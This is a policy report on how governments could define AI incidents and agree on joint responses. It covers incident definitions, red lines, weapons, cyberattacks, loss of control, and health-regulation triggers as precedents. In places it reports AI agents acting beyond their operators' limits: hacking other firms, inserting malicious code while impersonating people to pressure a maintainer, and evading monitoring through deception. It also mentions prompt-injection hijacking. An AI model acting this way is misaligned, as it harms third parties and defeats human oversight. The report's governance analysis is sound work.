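# Which AI harms justify joint international action: norms for responding to dangerous AI incidents

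## AI incidents, international norms and the range of joint responses

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm. The harm can occur far from the system's makers and their computers. In a mild case between May and July 2026, thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) used a German wiki to post messages to one another. The agents identified themselves as systems of OpenAI, an American company, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026).

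German officials cannot enter an American data centre and switch such agents off. International law lets a state legislate about conduct abroad that harms people at home, but forbids it to enforce that law on foreign soil without permission. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated that restriction in the *Lotus* case of 1927. The power to compel lies with the home state, which is the state with legal authority over the developer or the computers involved. In this report, a developer is a company or laboratory that trains advanced general-purpose AI models. If a developer in one country rents computers in another, both countries are home states.

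A harmed state has some leverage over companies that want to sell in its market. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (Hennis, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026). The EU's AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms, but lawyers disagree about how far EU law extends (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). A country with a small market has less leverage. To do more, a government needs help from the company's home state or other governments, which are unlikely to give it unless they agree that the harm warrants a response. Governments currently lack even a shared definition of such incidents.

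### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Much of the international work on definitions starts from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The notes to the definition interpret these categories broadly, counting psychological harm as harm to health, a company's financial loss as harm to property, and disinformation as a breach of rights. Incidents can result from deliberate misuse as well as malfunction.

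An AI hazard, in the same scheme, is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, fall under this second term. (From here on, "near miss" refers to cases where the harm avoided was serious.)

The scheme doesn't require anyone to report incidents, and it has no test for whether harm crosses a border. It also lets each jurisdiction decide what counts as serious. *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's account of the definitions, presents this flexibility as an advantage because regulators can use common reference points while each sets its own scope. But two governments can adopt the same terms and still disagree about whether a given event is serious.

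The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines incidents more narrowly because its definition triggers a legal duty to report. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a "serious incident" must lead to death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This leaves out near misses and harm to communities. Read literally, it also leaves out a power cut that engineers repair within a day. The duty, in *Article 73*, applies only to providers of "high-risk" systems on the EU market, and the EU has postponed its obligations on such systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. A separate article already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models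 to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

Three events involving OpenAI show how hard it is to tell which incidents must be reported. The company reported the German wiki incident, although Hennis, who writes for a firm that sells AI training, finds nothing in it that clearly meets the definition. A European Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable but that later incidents may not be. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 gives practical examples, and the Commission wants its approach to align with the OECD's reporting framework. Alignment would make the two vocabularies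 more similar, but the Act would still not cover near misses.

Near misses can reveal a weakness before anyone is harmed. Sidhu and colleagues find that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of them, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI (2025)*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats near-miss reporting as one of the main choices in designing an incident reporting system. Some rules have begun to address near misses. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models mentions them three times. A California law, SB 53, covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe, whether or not anyone is harmed.

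### Control incidents

On 16 October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), working with the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity, defined a category of incident that does not depend on harm. Their document calls these "SI control incidents". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order has told federal bodies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

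A control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set to define the task or preserve human oversight. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes this from an ordinary cybersecurity incident because the AI system is the source of the incident rather than a computer system being its target. The agencies' examples include agents that contact outsiders, move physical machinery or make payments without authority.

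The category covers only "uninstructed" actions, so it excludes any that the operator or an adversary directed. That rules out prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that hijacks an agent when the agent reads it. A bank that loses money to a hijacked agent is still harmed, and TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of a security firm, counts the exclusion among the document's blind spots. The agencies' answer, in effect, is to deal with such cases elsewhere. NIST is planning separate guidance on attacks against AI systems and on harm from misuse or malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

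The agencies also define a "control near-miss" as an event that nearly became a control incident. The term is easy to misread, because a near miss usually means an event that nearly caused harm. In July 2026, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that the investigators found no resulting harm. The event was a near miss in the usual sense, but a complete control incident under the American definition.

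A control incident is also different from loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' limits and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, reserve that term for failures of human oversight with potentially catastrophic consequences. If operators notice an agent exceeding its limits and shut it down, that is only a control incident.

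The definitions sort the same events differently:

| Event | OECD terms | EU AI Act | US practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent under test enters a stranger's server and damages nothing | Hazard, if harm was plausible | Not a serious incident | Control incident |
| A criminal uses a model to disable a hospital network and a patient dies | Serious incident | Serious incident | Outside the category |
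| Hidden text hijacks an agent, which sends money to a thief | Incident | Serious only if the loss is serious | Outside the category |
| A chatbot slightly worsens the health of many users over years | Incident, as a "series of events" | Unclear | Outside the category |

The last row is an example of standing harm, which continues at a low level across many people and has no single event that starts it.

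The victim of a control incident can see what an agent did to its machines but not what the operator had told the agent to do. To distinguish a control incident from a deliberate attack, a foreign government needs evidence from the developer's logs, which are held in the developer's home state. The NIST, NSA and CISA practices call on developers to notify the parties whose systems an agent compromised and to share timelines with them. But the practices are voluntary and intended mainly for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports.

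### What a norm is

Definitions classify events, but governments and developers also need norms for how to respond to them. A norm is a shared standard of what states or companies ought to do, whether or not it is legally binding. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink give the standard definition in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998): "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity".

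A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties under international law. It may express a norm, but states sometimes ignore treaties they have signed, and they follow some norms that no treaty contains. A voluntary pledge is a party's announcement of what it intends to do. It becomes evidence of a norm once others hold the party to it, especially if they expect the same of companies that never pledged. A habit is only a regular pattern of behavior. Suppose every developer happens to warn foreign governments before it publishes news of an incident, and then one stops. The practice was a norm if governments and rival developers treat the failure to warn as a wrong that needs an excuse, and a habit if nobody objects.

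A norm also gets its force from how others react to a breach. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, a report on covert propaganda campaigns, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) suggested that a coalition of states could agree not to use language models for propaganda and penalize states that did. They added that industries and research communities could set their own norms.

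Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages by which norms spread. In the first, emergence, committed people and organisations ("norm entrepreneurs") try to persuade a critical mass of states. The second, a cascade, begins after a tipping point, which they put at roughly a third of all states. Governments then join less because they are persuaded than because they want to look legitimate and feel pressure from their peers. In the last stage, internalisation, officials comply without debating the matter. Many norms stall before the tipping point. The campaign against anti-personnel landmines passed it without the United States, Russia or China, with about 60 states in favour by May 1997 and more than 120 signatures on a treaty that December. An AI norm could hardly work without such countries, because a state can give up its own mines alone but cannot switch off a model running in another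 state's territory.

### Five response steps

Joint responses differ in how much they require of the home state and the developer. They fall into five steps, from mildest to most severe.

Step 1 is to notify. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about incidents involving their models before they told the public, according to TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*. The developer has to detect the incident and be willing, or legally obliged, to disclose it. Its home state only has to allow the disclosure. The weak point is speed. OpenAI told Australia about one breach 84 days after it happened, according to TechRadar. A warning that late can help with repairs but does little for containment.

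At step 2 governments and companies share information and help one another, with the consent of everyone concerned. CISA has published a playbook, developed with federal, international and private partners, for voluntarily sharing information about AI cybersecurity incidents. The developer has the heaviest burden at this step, because it must hand over logs that may contain trade secrets or users' private data. The home state has to let technical material leave the country and may have to lend experts. The opinion piece in Eurasia Review argues that countries could agree on what a useful report should contain without agreeing on their AI laws. The record it proposes would cover the agent's assignment and tools, what it did beyond them, the evidence for that, how the operator contained it, the effects on outsiders and the conditions for a restart.

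Step 3 is a joint warning or a joint statement that names the party responsible. On 1 May 2026, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued guidance on the careful adoption of AI agents (CISA, 2026). Such advice about a class of products is milder than naming a culprit. Naming a culprit requires proof but not the home state's permission, though a powerful home state can retaliate. A break-in leaves traces on the victim's own machines, but Goldstein and colleagues point out that social media companies will struggle to tell whether a propaganda campaign used a language model unless developers help them.

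Step 4 is to restrict a system or a company jointly. The EU has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. According to Mondaq, the ban covers systems built for that purpose and those sold without reasonable safeguards against it. A foreign developer must change its product or leave the EU market. The developer's home state does not have to agree, as long as the restriction applies only within the EU. Stopping a model everywhere requires the home state to order it or the developer to choose to stop.

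Step 5 is to act against a state without its consent, and the example here has to be hypothetical. Suppose a model has escaped its operators' control and is disabling hospitals in several countries from a data centre in a state that refuses to intervene. Other governments might impose sanctions on that state, or break into the data centre's network and shut it down themselves. Although these measures by definition do not require the home state's cooperation, the developer's help would still be valuable, because outsiders may not know which machines to disable or whether copies of the model exist elsewhere.

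As governments move up this scale, they depend less on the home state's cooperation, and factual errors do more damage, from the few hours wasted by a mistaken notification to the war that a mistaken attack on a data centre could start. Any agreement on joint action therefore has to settle which harms are serious and international enough to concern states other than the one where they occur, what response each harm permits, and whether only the harmed states have to agree or the home state and the developer do as well.

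## Which harms could count as every country's concern

Joint action is costly even when it succeeds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), international coordination constrains national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules and can involve long negotiations between countries with different priorities. Most AI harms do not justify that price, because the country where they happen can deal with them. Four tests, drawn from international law and from writing on AI governance, help to pick out the exceptions:

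1. The harm spreads across borders.
2. It is irreversible.
3. The home state cannot or will not contain it.
4. People with different values already condemn it.

### The case for each test, and a counterexample

A state has too little reason to prevent harm to people abroad, who have no vote in that state and little access to its courts. Economists call such harm an externality, and *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) attributes the growth of global AI initiatives partly to externalities of this kind. National rules may not protect even the country that passes them, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), because people can use AI products from abroad and the effects of accidents and misuse also cross borders. Customary international law (unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding) already obliges each state to take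 reasonable care that activities under its control do not harm other states, as Chesterman explains in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021).

A harm does not become every country's concern just by crossing a border. An American translation program may take work from translators in Senegal. Their loss is real, but it results from ordinary competition, and no government expects the United States to answer for it.

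Irreversibility matters because most law works after the event. A court awards damages or a regulator imposes a fine, and the prospect of such penalties deters others. This doesn't help if nobody can recover from the first offence. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a blog post on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that fines and even criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that permanently ends human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, takes this reasoning furthest. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states to "assist, encourage, or induce" others to build nuclear weapons. The draft treats a similar promise as too weak for AI far more capable than humans, because even one escape anywhere would be unacceptable. It would oblige each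 party to prevent the development of such systems throughout its territory.

Every death is irreversible, but most deaths are a domestic matter. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. American investigators and courts handled the case, and no foreign government had reason to step in.

Other governments need to do little more than ask the home state to deal with a harm, unless it fails to. It may lack the skill or legal powers, in which case they can help it, or it may be protecting a valuable company, in which case they have to press it. Countries without leading AI developers are especially exposed to such failures. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied the rules of twenty of them, counting the EU as one, and observed that each must govern models made elsewhere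 by companies "it cannot license or tax".

A home state can also be right to refuse another government's demand. If a foreign government demanded that the United States stop an American chatbot from mocking that government's president, American officials would decline because their constitution protects such speech. Few people outside the foreign government would want other countries to overrule that decision.

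Shared condemnation makes agreement possible between governments that have little else in common. A communist state and a Catholic one may oppose nerve gas for different reasons, but they can ban it without agreeing on those reasons. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, members of an expert council list three properties of a good prohibition: it should be clear, the conduct should be obviously unacceptable, and the rule should hold across places and times. They concede that some popular candidates fall short. For example, jurisdictions define defamation differently and disagree about which groups the law should protect from discrimination. However, condemnation alone does little to show that joint action is needed, since every society condemns burglary but leaves it to the local police.

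Each of the four tests supports joint action for a different reason. Spread across borders gives other states a stake in the harm, irreversibility is a reason to act before the harm occurs, the home state's failure makes outside help necessary, and shared condemnation makes that help politically possible. A harm that meets only two or three of the tests may still justify milder responses such as notification, which takes little effort, but sanctions or a worldwide restriction need a stronger case.

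### Red lines on uses and on behaviour

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is the most prominent attempt to turn shared condemnation into a list of prohibitions. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. It launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with the support of more than 200 prominent individuals and 50 organisations, and has since grown to more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations.

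The campaign defines a red line as a specific prohibition on an AI use or behaviour "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the idea to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. Unlike ordinary regulation, a red line doesn't let a company run a risk even if it manages the risk well.

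Limits on uses apply to people, while limits on behaviour apply to the system itself, whatever its user wants. For instance, a limit on use could forbid police from deploying a system for mass surveillance, although the system would still be able to do it. In the OECD blog post's surveillance example, a limit on behaviour means that an AI agent must never track the neighbours' movements, even if its owner asks it to for security. The World Economic Forum article explains that governments would normally enforce a limit on use by penalising violations, whereas a limit on behaviour may require proof of safety before release.

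The distinction affects whom governments pursue after an incident. Investigators look for the person or organisation that broke a limit on use, who may be in any country, but they go to the developer, and therefore the developer's home state, when a system breaks a limit on behaviour. Most existing rules limit use. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, prohibitions on what someone does with a system outnumber prohibitions on what a system can do by nearly four to one. Governments therefore tend to begin enforcement only after somebody has done harm.

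Limits on behaviour would let regulators act earlier, but developers may be unable to show that they comply. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, puts the burden of proof on developers and suggests rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The OECD blog post concludes that developers of large language models probably cannot meet that burden today, because nobody can yet trace in detail why such a model produces a given output, and because determined users keep finding prompts that defeat its safeguards.

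The Global Call offers ten examples and endorses none of them. Six concern uses of AI, including handing it nuclear launch decisions, mass surveillance and posing as a human. The other four concern AI behaviour: cyberattack, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and the inability to be shut down. The campaign says it names no final list because scientists and diplomats must negotiate the definitions. A practical reason is that the signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist and PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful models, and it is hard to imagine a detailed list that would suit both. The signatories have therefore agreed that there should be red lines, but not on where to draw them.

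The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* goes further into detail. It summarises a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference that met in London on 4 December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed which risks nobody should be allowed to run. They arrived at seven areas:

- manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety
- loss of control
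- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- offensive cyber capabilities
- autonomous control of critical infrastructure
- autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

The specific lines in the summary had "notable support" among participants but not full consensus. The Global Call's organisers report that much the same risks came up "independently" at six workshops in five countries, but the campaign convened all six, which makes this weaker evidence of convergence. The workshops' common list also omits human rights and justice, the category in which the London participants had placed political surveillance and criminal sentencing by AI.

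### Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons

Of the candidate harms, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons has the strongest existing rules against it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its parties to develop or stockpile biological weapons or to help anyone else get them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does the same for chemical weapons, and its inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stocks. Nearly every state belongs to both. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, restricts nuclear weapons to five recognised powers, though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. These treaties bind states, but a person who asks a chatbot how to make such a weapon probably doesn't work for one. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, covers part of that gap by requiring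 every state to outlaw attempts by private groups to acquire these weapons, as well as assistance with them.

AI help with making biological or chemical weapons does well on all four tests. An engineered disease would spread across borders, and nobody could undo the deaths. A nerve-gas attack may stay within one city, but people in other cities can consult the same model. While the developer runs the model on its own servers, its home state can usually contain the problem by ordering better safeguards. Once the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), neither the developer nor the state can recall the copies.

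There is no agreement on how much help with making a weapon is too much. A page of chemistry that is useless to a layperson may supply what a graduate student lacks, and for this reason the World Economic Forum article lists advice on weapons among the lines that are hard to define. Companies and regulators use the phrase "meaningful uplift" to a weapon-maker, which Jackson and colleagues consider too vague to enforce consistently because it has no numerical threshold. Resolution 1540 does not settle the question, because a developer whose model accidentally helps a terrorist is hardly an accomplice in the usual legal sense.

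Several of the London participants opposed a new treaty, which might be weaker than the existing ones. They preferred to have courts and treaty bodies interpret the existing conventions to cover AI. The advantage is that states have already consented to the basic prohibition. But litigation is slow, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers the most frightening case, has no inspectors.

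### Attacks on critical infrastructure

In 2015 a UN group of government experts from twenty states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for state conduct in cyberspace. Under these norms, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber operations that breach its legal obligations and intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure. It should not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts, and it should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose infrastructure is under attack. The General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the group's report.

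The norms also depend heavily on knowledge and intent. If an AI agent breaks into a water utility without instructions, no state intended the damage, and the home state may not know of it. The norms can still help, because the home state does know once the victim's government sends a warning. Ignoring a request for help would then seem to depart from what the experts agreed. Notification would therefore strengthen the case for the other response steps.

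The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001 covers criminal attacks and sets out procedures for sharing evidence. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes the convention as a model for joint investigations of AI misuse, but Russia and China are not parties to it.

Cyberattacks have mixed results on the tests. Damage can spread across borders through shared power grids and payment systems. Engineers can usually restore a service, but patients may die while it is down. The home state can often stop an AI agent that runs on servers in its territory. Governments condemn these attacks in peacetime, but many armed forces prepare to carry them out in war, and the law of war sometimes permits them. A limit on AI behaviour is also hard to apply here. One version in the Global Call would cover AI that finds and exploits unknown software flaws faster than defenders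 can repair them. Defenders want the same skill to find the flaws first, so a workable rule would probably have to govern the release and use of such systems rather than the capability.

### Loss of control

No treaty mentions loss of control of an AI system, so the general duty of care toward other states applies. Chesterman shows that this duty might require little. Courts measure the care due by the nature of the activity, the scientific knowledge of the time and the state's capabilities. A state that regulated its developers sensibly but still saw one lose control of a system would owe its neighbours little more than a warning. He adds that a warning may not be enough to avert a catastrophe. His later essay, *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), identifies the absence of red lines for uncontrollable AI as the main deficit in global governance.

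The harm meets the containment test almost by definition, since the operators themselves cannot reliably stop the system. It could spread wherever there are computers to run copies of the system. Its reversibility depends on the case. Operators may regain control after a week, but the argument for acting early rests on the possibility that they never will. Shared condemnation is harder to judge because nobody defends the outcome, but governments disagree about how likely it is and how much they should give up to prevent it.

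Some parts of the problem would be easier to negotiate than others. The OECD blog post says "power-seeking" is difficult to test for, because an agent that gathers computing power may only be doing its job well. It contrasts this with self-replication without human approval, which testers can check for because it involves identifiable actions. The London participants discussed a ban on systems that update their own weights in real time, and a rule against giving advanced models direct access to the hardware they run on or to large financial services. They also saw that such rules might fail, because AI already helps to train its successors, which makes any threshold for self-improvement look arbitrary, and because governments may claim exemptions for national security. Any universal rule would need the United States and China to coordinate.

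National law provides little basis for deciding which harms concern every country. Schwab and colleagues found that only a few jurisdictions have prohibitions in the gravest areas of risk. More than half of these prohibitions concern loss of control, and nearly three-quarters of those come from the United Arab Emirates.

### Sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults

The 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child requires states to protect children from sexual exploitation, including in pornography. Every UN member except the United States has ratified it. A 2000 protocol, which the United States has joined, requires parties to criminalise the production and distribution of child pornography. It defines child pornography as "any representation, by whatever means" of a child in real or simulated sexual activity.

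That wording seems broad enough for AI, but states still differ over images of children who do not exist. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, allows a party to limit the offence to material showing an existing person. Most of these laws address the people who make and share the images, not the systems that can produce them. The London participants wanted a rule against publicly available systems that can generate such material. One reason to focus on the developer, according to Schwab and colleagues, is that its choice of training data and its safety tuning determine whether a model can generate these images, while the images may appear in any country the model reaches.

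The law protects adults much less. The same cybercrime convention makes it an offence to share intimate images without consent, but its definition refers to a recording of something that was private at the time. A fabricated picture records nothing, so on its face the definition leaves out deepfakes. Governments also object to these images for different reasons, some because of the lack of consent and others because of the nudity. They could still agree to ban the images, although a state that punishes indecency might treat the victim badly too. The London summary proposes no line for adults. By contrast, the Global South Alliance's *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026), a submission by a coalition of civil-society groups to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, lists non-consensual intimate deepfakes among the systems that deserve a moratorium.

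Both kinds of image cross borders easily, and victims can rarely get every copy removed. But the images harm people one at a time, so police cooperation and restrictions on products seem more suitable than emergency measures against a state.

### Election manipulation

Two general rules protect elections. The principle of non-intervention forbids states from coercing each other over matters such as the choice of political system, as the International Court of Justice held in *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 gives citizens the right to genuine elections in which they can freely express their will.

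States do not agree that harm from persuasion is every country's concern. They have not settled whether lying to another country's voters amounts to coercion, and many constitutions protect political speech, including much that is false. Often no foreign state is involved. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes altered audio clips and automated accounts that spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election and worsened ethnic tensions. In Ghana, a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write comments on its own social media posts around the presidential election. OpenAI banned the accounts, so no government needed to act.

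The damage can also sometimes be repaired. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024, after reports of a covert campaign on TikTok, and the country voted again the following May. This remedy was expensive and bitterly disputed.

The Global Call suggests a narrower rule against deploying AI to manipulate large populations if that AI is demonstrably more persuasive than human experts. The London participants proposed measuring this with controlled studies that compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI alone. Regulators could learn from such a study that a system persuades better than a person does, but they would still have to decide how much persuasion is too much.

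### Psychological harm to users

The London participants worried about chatbots that feed delusions or encourage suicide, and about products that keep children's attention at the expense of their development. International law has only a very general rule on these harms, the right under a 1966 covenant to the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health. Most of the relevant law is domestic, such as product safety and consumer protection law.

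The main obstacle is proving the harm, because its effects differ from person to person and often appear late. Some participants feared that industry demands for "quantifiable evidence" would mean that governments never act. States also have only a weak incentive to cooperate because the harm is ongoing. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) contrasts acute dangers, which can push governments into urgent coordination, with gradual and diffuse ones, where each government waits for others to act. Chesterman draws a similar contrast between the ozone layer, which states succeeded in protecting, and the climate. He writes that joint action is easiest when the goal is narrow and shared.

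Joint action may also be unnecessary for this harm because the users' own government can press the foreign chatbot company directly if the country's market is large enough. A country harmed by a runaway agent would instead depend on the home state. A narrow rule on chatbots might still win wide agreement, since hardly anyone defends a system that encourages a child's suicide. Societies will differ, however, over adults who form romantic attachments to chatbots.

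| Harm | Crosses borders | Irreversible | Home state fails to contain it | Condemned across values | Where agreement stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Likely once the weights are public | Yes | How much help is too much |
| Attacks on critical infrastructure | Often | Partly | Sometimes | In peacetime | Uninstructed agents, wartime targets |
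| Loss of control | Yes | Possibly | Almost by definition | The outcome, yes; the size of the risk is in dispute | No specific rule exists |
| Sexual images of children | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Children who do not exist, duties on developers |
| Sexual images of non-consenting adults | Yes | Yes | Often | Mostly | Fabricated images |
| Election manipulation | Sometimes | Partly | Sometimes | In general terms | Persuasion that is not coercion |
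| Psychological harm to users | The product does | In the worst cases | The users' own state can act | Only extreme cases | Proof of cause, adult choice |

Domestic AI law has different priorities. In the EU, Brazil, the UK and Taiwan, Schwab and colleagues found that all but one of the prohibitions concern manipulation, children's safety, or human rights and justice. Legislators acted where they could build on existing criminal or online safety law. The study leaves out defence and national security law, which may contain more prohibitions. The gap hardly matters for weapons, because treaties already exist. Loss of control has no treaty and little national law, so negotiators would have to start almost from nothing.

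### Whose harms make the list

Critics from poorer countries object that short lists reflect what powerful states fear. In its *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026), the Global South Alliance supports red lines but wants to base them on human rights, and it asks the UN to move beyond a narrow focus on "AI safety". It is concerned with harms that are already happening, including the exploitation of workers who label data and "ethics dumping", in which companies try out experimental AI in countries with no rules against it. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues similarly about security policy that institutions in rich countries define safety in terms of the most advanced models and human extinction, while people in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America face surveillance by much simpler imported systems.

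The record of participation gives the critics some support. Chesterman reports that in 2024 the UN counted seven leading international AI initiatives. Only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all of them, and about a hundred states belonged to none. African governments have concentrated on immediate risks, according to *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026). Kenya's national strategy, for example, lists labour displacement, the power of platforms and "data colonialism". The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asks in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) that these countries have a substantive part in setting safety standards.

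One reply is that harms make a short list because the law doesn't yet cover them, not because they matter more than others. Chesterman thinks existing human rights and product liability law can deal with bias and ordinary safety if governments apply it to AI, but that nothing yet deals with uncontrollable systems. A second reply is that poorer countries need protection from catastrophe as much as anyone. Segun and colleagues agree that others have left African views out, but they still call the risks of the most advanced models universal, though unequally distributed. An engineered pandemic would probably do most damage where hospitals are scarce. The risks on the short lists are also more than "hypothetical", contrary to what the Alliance's submission suggests. Three months after the submission appeared, the UK's AI Security Institute reported nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents against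 real systems and people in ten test runs.

The first reply works only where someone enforces the existing law. Global Partners Digital (2026), a human rights organisation, agrees that the law already covers biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing, and concludes that red lines should restate it for AI. Exported surveillance does fairly well on the four tests. The systems cross borders, and years spent in prison can't be given back. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021 that calls for a ban on AI for mass surveillance. Neither state involved has much reason to contain the harm, because the exporter profits from the sale and the buyer is often the one doing the harm. Ugandan police say facial-recognition cameras from the Chinese company Huawei helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists there fear the cameras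 will be used for political purposes. China and Uganda both belong to UNESCO. This harm stays off a minimal list because some of the governments whose consent the list needs are inflicting it.

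## From a named harm to a trigger for action

Suppose governments agree that nobody may help a terrorist make nerve gas. A developer then finds that its chatbot gave an unknown user most of a working recipe, and the user has since closed the account. Nobody has died, and perhaps nobody will. The developer can't tell from the agreement whether to alert anyone, whom to alert or how soon. The agreement also needs a trigger, which is a condition that calls for an international response once it is met.

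The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes red lines as theoretical thresholds that governments can refine and enforce using evidence from incident monitoring. Governments have good reasons to choose triggers before a crisis. Chatham House, a London policy institute, warns that complete improvisation would probably take too long and recommends off-the-shelf tools for particular situations. It concedes that states will use these tools only if they have the political will at the time. Public health and nuclear safety have had predefined triggers for decades.

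### Disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents

The International Health Regulations, which the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in 2005, bind nearly every country. Annex 2 provides two routes to notification. Four diseases are always notifiable: smallpox, polio from wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. A single case is enough, however mild. For other events, national health officials ask four questions:

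- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. Eleven of the sixteen possible combinations of answers lead to notification, so the test favours reporting. Officials don't have to know the cause first. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) consider the always-notify list the clearest precedent for an AI trigger that does not wait for harm. The list worked as intended in April 2009, when the United States notified the WHO of a new influenza strain that later caused a pandemic. The strain had been found in two Californian children, both of whom had recovered.

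When a state notifies the WHO of an event, the Director-General decides separately whether to declare an emergency, with advice from a committee of experts. A state can therefore report a doubtful event without committing anyone to a response.

Compliance with the International Health Regulations is hard to measure because an outbreak that a government conceals leaves no public record. The known cases are mixed. On 31 December 2019, the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website and from online reports, not from a notification by the Chinese government. It asked Beijing for information the next day and received it on 3 January, although the regulations require an initial reply within 24 hours. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern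 Africa, against the WHO's advice. The regulations are meant to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade but contain no penalty for it, which gives other governments a reason to delay reporting a new variant.

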